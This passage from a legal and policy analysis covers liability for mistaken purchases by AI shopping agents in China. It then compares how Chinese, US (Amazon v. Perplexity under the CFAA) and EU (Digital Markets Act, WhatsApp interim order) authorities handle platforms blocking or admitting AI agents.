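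A provider can shift losses to its customers by asking them to confirm every purchase. People who use an agent to save time often confirm without reading the prompt, so a court should consider what the prompt displayed as well as whether the customer confirmed.

If the agent paid by itself, the guest might claim the payment was unauthorised. Under the E-Commerce Law, the payment company bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it proves the customer was at fault. This is the most generous rule available to the guest, but it probably doesn't apply. If the guest had allowed the agent to spend up to 400 yuan on hotels, a 330-yuan hotel payment was within that permission, and the payment company never saw the word "refundable".

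The rule would fit better if a thief hijacked the agent, but the payment company might argue that the guest was careless to give software access to a payment account. The law requires customers to look after their passwords, and courts haven't settled whether letting an agent use an account breaks that duty.

Central bank rules from 2016 already limit daily payments from an account balance according to how well the payment company verifies the customer. A company that checks two kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint, can let a customer spend up to 5,000 yuan a day without a digital certificate or electronic signature. With fewer than two, the limit is 1,000 yuan and the company must promise to cover losses in full. An agent paying without a fingerprint would seem to fall under the second rule. But the promise was meant for fraud, and a payment company would resist using it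 to refund a hotel guest who got a real room at the wrong rate.

A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only under certain conditions, for example on one device or with one merchant. In 2016 the central bank told banks and payment companies to use tokens to reduce leaks of card data. An agent could receive a token that works only for hotels, up to 400 yuan, until Friday. Like a spending limit, this would stop a thief from emptying the account but would let the wrong booking through. To stop that booking, the payment order would have to include the customer's condition, and the payment company would have to check it against the seller's terms.

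The payment association's non-binding pact of August 2026, which the central bank guided, is the clearest sign of official thinking. Its identity checks and spending limits would settle many disputes about whether a payment was authorised, but not who pays when an agent uses an authorised payment to book the wrong room.

The closest binding rules, issued by the central bank and seven other authorities in April 2026, cover the marketing of financial products. Han Kun explains that platforms marketing these products for financial institutions may not take part in transferring funds or advise customers interactively. Payment companies may not list loans among the ways to pay and must show them separately at checkout. An agent that only pays for a room isn't marketing a financial product, but one that suggested borrowing the 330 yuan might break these rules.

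Financial regulators have also been working on AI guidelines for banks and insurers. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that these require a risk committee to approve high-risk uses and companies to file external models with CAC. The guidelines concern a bank's own use of AI, so they wouldn't cover how the bank should handle a payment sent by a customer's agent.

### Personal data and proof

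The agent also had to give the booking site the guest's name and phone number. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that harms someone by mishandling their data has to compensate them unless it proves that it wasn't at fault. If the agent had sent the guest's details to ten hotels to compare rates, the guest could use this rule against the provider. The rule doesn't cover the wrong rate, because that loss came from the choice of room.

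Data law may be more useful for getting evidence. The right to a copy of one's personal data should cover what the guest typed to Xiaowei, even though the conversation disappears from view when the session ends. The E-Commerce Law requires platforms to keep transaction information for at least three years, but it's unclear whether a chat before an order counts as transaction information.

The Supreme People's Court also addressed unequal access to evidence. According to Legal Daily, judges can collect or preserve evidence that a party can't get for itself. If a company holding electronic data refuses to hand it over without good reason, judges can presume that the other side's claim is true. So a guest with a screenshot of the request and a receipt for a non-refundable room could ask the court to order Tencent to produce the rest of the evidence.

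When AI output is used as evidence, judges should look at how the prompt was written and whether repeated tests give consistent results. If the agent books non-refundable rooms in 30 of 100 repeated requests, the provider will find it hard to call the mistake a rare accident. If it does so in only one of the 100, that defense is much stronger, although the provider may have updated the model since the original booking.

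In copyright cases, the court went further and required developers to prove facts about their training data and how their models run. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that outsiders can't get this evidence. They also can't see how an agent chose a hotel, so lower courts have good reason to ask providers of shopping agents for similar proof.

### Does the reasoning from super-apps carry over?

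Regulators made platforms responsible for merchants largely because the platforms controlled which merchants could join and how customers paid. In the fake cake shop cases, the platforms could have checked the shops' licences but didn't. The hotel here is real, licensed and willing to provide the room, so even thorough merchant checks would not have stopped this booking.

A person who books by hand in WeChat and taps the wrong rate has made that choice alone. When an agent does the booking, another company is also involved in the choice.

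| | Booking by hand | In-house agent | Outside agent using the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admits the booking site | Super-app | Super-app | Super-app |
| Chooses the room | User | Super-app's AI and the site's software | Outside provider's AI |
| Handles the payment | Super-app's payment company | Super-app's payment company | Super-app's payment company |
| Has a record of the request | Nobody | Super-app | Outside provider |

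The old reasoning fits an in-house agent well. Tencent admits the booking site to Xiaowei, influences the choice of room, takes the payment and has the record. It could require every hotel function to include refund terms, and could have its AI compare them with the user's request before showing the payment button. The super-app cases would support making Tencent responsible for doing both, though existing laws don't clearly do so.

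An outside agent is different because ByteDance controls neither which merchants are admitted nor the payment. Under the super-app test, ByteDance would owe the guest nothing, although only its software had the guest's request for a refundable room. The principle Li described for copyright, that responsibility should match control and duty of care, works better here. ByteDance controlled the choice, so it should be responsible for it. WeChat would still be responsible for admitting a fake hotel, and the payment company for paying the wrong person.

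A clear rule of this kind could also give the apps less reason to keep outside agents out, because liability would be less uncertain. If the agent's provider had to pay, the platform would face less risk, though it would still have to deal with angry customers.

The rule would work for ByteDance, which can afford refunds, but less well for a small company that goes bankrupt after a bad software update. Regulators could require small companies to buy insurance or leave a deposit, as Tencent already can require of sellers in risky trades. Open-source agents are a harder case because, according to People's Court Daily, the Opinion lets courts clear someone who provides code for free and has openly explained its functions and safety risks. A guest who installed and ran such an agent alone would probably have to bear the 330 yuan.

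## Which lessons hold outside China?

Some of China's results would probably carry over to other countries because they rest on ordinary competition or consumer law. The quickest results, such as the opening of links, relied on powers that few other governments have. China hasn't moved as quickly on AI agents. In June 2026 the European Union ordered Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp, while Chinese app owners could still turn agents away. In the United States, the main case so far is a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

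### What the Chinese results depended on

Most online business in China passes through a few apps, so officials can reach most of the market by talking to a few companies. SAMR gave 34 of them a deadline in a single meeting in 2021. MIIT was able to build its register of mini-programs largely because developers already had to go through WeChat and its competitors. Apple's and Google's app stores are the nearest equivalent elsewhere, and both companies already review apps. But Americans and Europeans also buy from ordinary websites, which don't need a platform's approval, so checks modelled on mini-programs would miss many shops.

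Chinese phones run Android without Google's services, and each phone maker controls its own version, so ZTE could let ByteDance's assistant operate other companies' apps. Elsewhere, Google attaches conditions to the services most phone makers want, and it has its own assistant, Gemini. In China, each app owner now tells ByteDance whether to keep the assistant out of its app. This suits a country where no single company controls Android, whereas a European regulator can give its orders to Google.

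Officials' power to summon companies produced the widest changes, including open links and the end of late fines for many delivery riders. In 2025 market regulators across China sent 2,951 reminder letters and 268 interview notices over competition matters, according to Lifang & Partners' *Weekly News* (2026). SAMR concluded 22 monopoly cases that year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of the letters concerned local governments, but they show that officials turn to letters and interviews before formal cases. Companies comply partly because the same state licenses them and can stop their app updates, as MIIT did to Tencent in 2021. An American company that received such a letter could ignore it and wait for the agency to sue.

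Chinese courts also support government policy. In its report on 2025, the Supreme People's Court described an exclusive-dealing case between two big, unnamed e-commerce companies. The judges steered them towards connecting their services and jointly promoting consumption, both government goals. The court could also issue nationwide guidance on AI disputes before many had reached a judge, whereas American judges mostly have to wait for a case and then decide only that one.

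China's filing requirement grew out of its control of online content, which is why it covers services that can sway public opinion. An American version would face constitutional limits on regulating speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they moderate certain content. Letting users turn off personalised recommendations doesn't require a registry. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling.

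The exclusive-dealing fines depended least on Chinese conditions. SAMR defined a market, proved dominance and showed harm, much as a European authority would. Its advantage was speed, as it decided its case against Trip.com in about six months. In a similar US case, the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it among other things of punishing sellers who charged less elsewhere, and the judge set the trial for February 2027.

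### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a program to a website. Amazon could have used this string to recognise and block the Assistant. On 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into the store and told it to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November.

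Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

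On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she thought the question was close. Perplexity had customers' permission to enter their password-protected accounts, but she found that it had probably done so without Amazon's. Her ruling in effect required the double authorisation that Chinese platforms ask for, from both the user and the platform. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, similarly held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to enter Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop.

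The order barred Perplexity from sending agents into the protected parts of Amazon and from creating accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order did not take effect, because the judge delayed it for seven days and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal.

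The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It looked closely at how Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's computer asks Amazon for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries it out in the browser.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges held that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool, and that a tool can't be the "person" the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) refers to. They added that courts should read the CFAA's ambiguities narrowly because it is also a criminal law. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for letting software shop for them.

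The Doubao phone worked similarly, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning its user would have been the one opening WeChat. The Guangzhou court that restrained an agent in April asked instead whether the software bypassed technical measures, which an agent can do regardless of who counts as its user.

The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that agents with more autonomy, or with direct connections to a website's servers, could still violate the CFAA. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections. This gives developers a legal reason to run agents inside the user's logged-in browser, where the agents can see whatever the user sees. Chinese banks and messaging companies object to that access.

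### What Amazon did next

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to rehear the case (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the lawsuit is now back before the district court. The complaint Amazon filed there on 21 September relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did. That could matter a great deal, since the appeal depended on what those servers did.

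Amazon has a good basis for the contract claim. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its ruling left Amazon free to control access through the terms its customers agree to. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the customers, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. He also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab concert tickets. The Chinese court that ruled against the device for grabbing delivery orders reached a similar result.

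The successful appeal didn't give agents a right to use Amazon's store either. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to exclude Amazon from the assistant. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages. That complaint is closer to the commercial motive that Chinese critics see in Taobao's refusal.

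Meta could sue, but American antitrust law makes that difficult. In 2004 the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose whom it deals with, so Amazon can refuse an agent access for almost any reason. An agent that gains access anyway may not be breaking hacking law, though.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has the kind of gatekeeper list that SAMR drafted in 2021 but never adopted. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper if, among other things, one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company's duties then apply without proof of dominance. The DMA bans gatekeepers from imposing lowest-price rules like Trip.com's, and the booking site Booking.com dropped its own in Europe in 2024, while SAMR had to investigate Trip.com before it could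 act.

Two of the duties matter most for agents. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free access to the features its own services use, though it may take necessary measures to protect the system. A gatekeeper also may not rank its own products above competitors'. The DMA defines ranking to include suggestions by virtual assistants, even when the assistant gives only one result, so the rule would cover an agent that names a single café and shows no list.

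The second duty has had little application, however. The Commission can designate "virtual assistants", but it had designated none when it opened its proceedings on Android in January 2026. Until it does, the duty does not cover an assistant that steers lunch orders to its owner's partners, unless the assistant is part of a designated service such as a search engine.

The first duty already helps AI assistants, at least on phones. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must give rival AI services the Android features that Gemini uses. A parallel proceeding covers the search data Google must share and whether AI chatbot companies qualify for it. The DMA gives the Commission six months to decide, so both decisions were due in late July. If the Commission met that deadline, Google now has binding instructions.

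The same procedure took six months with Apple, from September 2024 to March 2025, and Apple then went to court. Apple has also withheld some features from European users, such as controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blames the DMA. Chinese officials haven't had that problem with Tencent, which has no larger market elsewhere.

Even a complete victory over Google wouldn't give an agent access to online shops. A rival assistant might gain the power to see the screen and press buttons, as Doubao did, but apps could still block it. Amazon's marketplace is a designated service, so customers can authorise another company to receive their data from it continuously. Like the Chinese right to transfer data, this lets an agent learn what someone bought but not place the next order.

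### AI assistants on WhatsApp

The DMA also requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, but an AI assistant isn't a messaging service, which may be why the Commission turned to ordinary antitrust law.

Other companies' AI assistants reached WhatsApp users through an interface meant for businesses. Users messaged an assistant as a contact, as they would an airline. In October 2025 Meta said it would bar companies whose main service was AI from the interface. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app when the ban took effect on 15 January 2026, but most Europeans lost access there to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026).

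The European Commission (2026) opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal charges in February. In March Meta offered to let rivals back for a fee. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) reports that the Commission treated the fee as having the same effect as the ban. In May Meta made access free for one month. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025.

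This was an interim measure, which the Commission may use when a company seems at first sight to have broken competition law and waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. It had used one only once before in the past two decades, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. The Commission provisionally found that WhatsApp had made Meta dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. In the 2014 Qihoo case, Chinese judges had decided that Tencent was not dominant.

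Meta said it would appeal and called the order overreach. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports Meta's complaint that some of the world's largest companies would be using a paid product for free. That objection is fair for OpenAI but weaker for Luzia. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, which now includes an Italian case. Italy's competition authority had issued its own interim order in December 2025, telling Meta to suspend the terms that shut out rival chatbots. Turkey's competition authority opened its own investigation in June and, according to Lifang & Partners, gave Meta a month to stop hindering rival chatbots.

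In its WhatsApp order, a regulator rejected a price for access, an issue that China's order on links had left open. But the WhatsApp order covers much less than the Doubao phone tried to do. An assistant that appears as a contact reads only what people send it, and it can't open other chats or pay for anything. Meta therefore had weaker security reasons for a ban than WeChat had in December 2025.

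### The same questions in three places

| | China | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may refuse an agent? | In practice, any app owner | Any website owner | Any app owner, unless the DMA or an antitrust order forbids it |
| On what grounds? | Usually security or user data; no authority has said which reasons suffice for agents | The site's own terms | Dominant companies need a good reason; operating-system owners may take only necessary protective measures |
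| Who decides a dispute? | Courts, SAMR or MIIT | Federal courts | The Commission or national competition authorities, with review by the courts |
| How fast? | No known ruling on a refusal after a year | Four months to an injunction, nine to its reversal | Under five months from WhatsApp's ban to the Commission's order |
| What can a blocked agent do? | Complain to a regulator or sue | Sue under antitrust law, with poor odds | Complain to the Commission or sue in a national court |

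The speeds in the table measure different things. The American case measures how long a website took to get a court order against an agent and then lose it, while the European one measures how long a regulator took to reopen an interface. Neither the Commission nor an American court has ordered a shop to let an agent buy things.

### Early intervention or unchecked discretion?

Admirers of the Chinese approach can point to WeChat, where rivals' links began to open in private chats eight days after MIIT's order, and to CAC, which got competing delivery platforms to change together by setting a common deadline. A lawsuit against one company can't easily do that, and the Amazon case has gone on for a year without settling whether a shop's terms can keep agents out.

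But the record is better evidence that Chinese regulators move fast once they start than that they start early. WeChat was blocking Didi's competitors by 2014, seven years before MIIT's order, and Alibaba's exclusive dealing had run for more than five years when SAMR opened its case. With agents, Chinese officials have moved early mainly on payments, through the payment association's pact, and nobody has yet shown that the pact prevents losses. On access, the Commission acted within months: it issued formal charges, gave Meta a chance to reply and explained its reasons in the order.

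Meta also made concessions to the Commission, changing its policy in March and again in May, before the Commission issued its order on 9 June. By then Meta faced the Commission's charges, a possible fine and the Italian order, all of which it could contest in court. A government without China's hold over companies can probably win such concessions only if it has a credible case.

The best evidence that other countries shouldn't copy the discretion China gives its regulators is the disappearance of ChatGPT mini-programs from WeChat in 2023. If Nikkei was right, officials used the same kind of private instruction that opened links to Taobao, and developers had no published order to challenge. The freeze on new cake shops is milder evidence because SAMR announced it. Officials can abuse formal powers too, but a published decision gives the people it harms something to appeal against.

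MIIT's three-part test for links is easier to adopt elsewhere without copying the way MIIT imposed it. The European Commission could include a similarly simple test for rival assistants in its instructions to Google, in a public decision that Google could contest. No US agency has equivalent power over Amazon or Google, so the next American rule on shopping agents will probably come from a judge interpreting Amazon's conditions of use.
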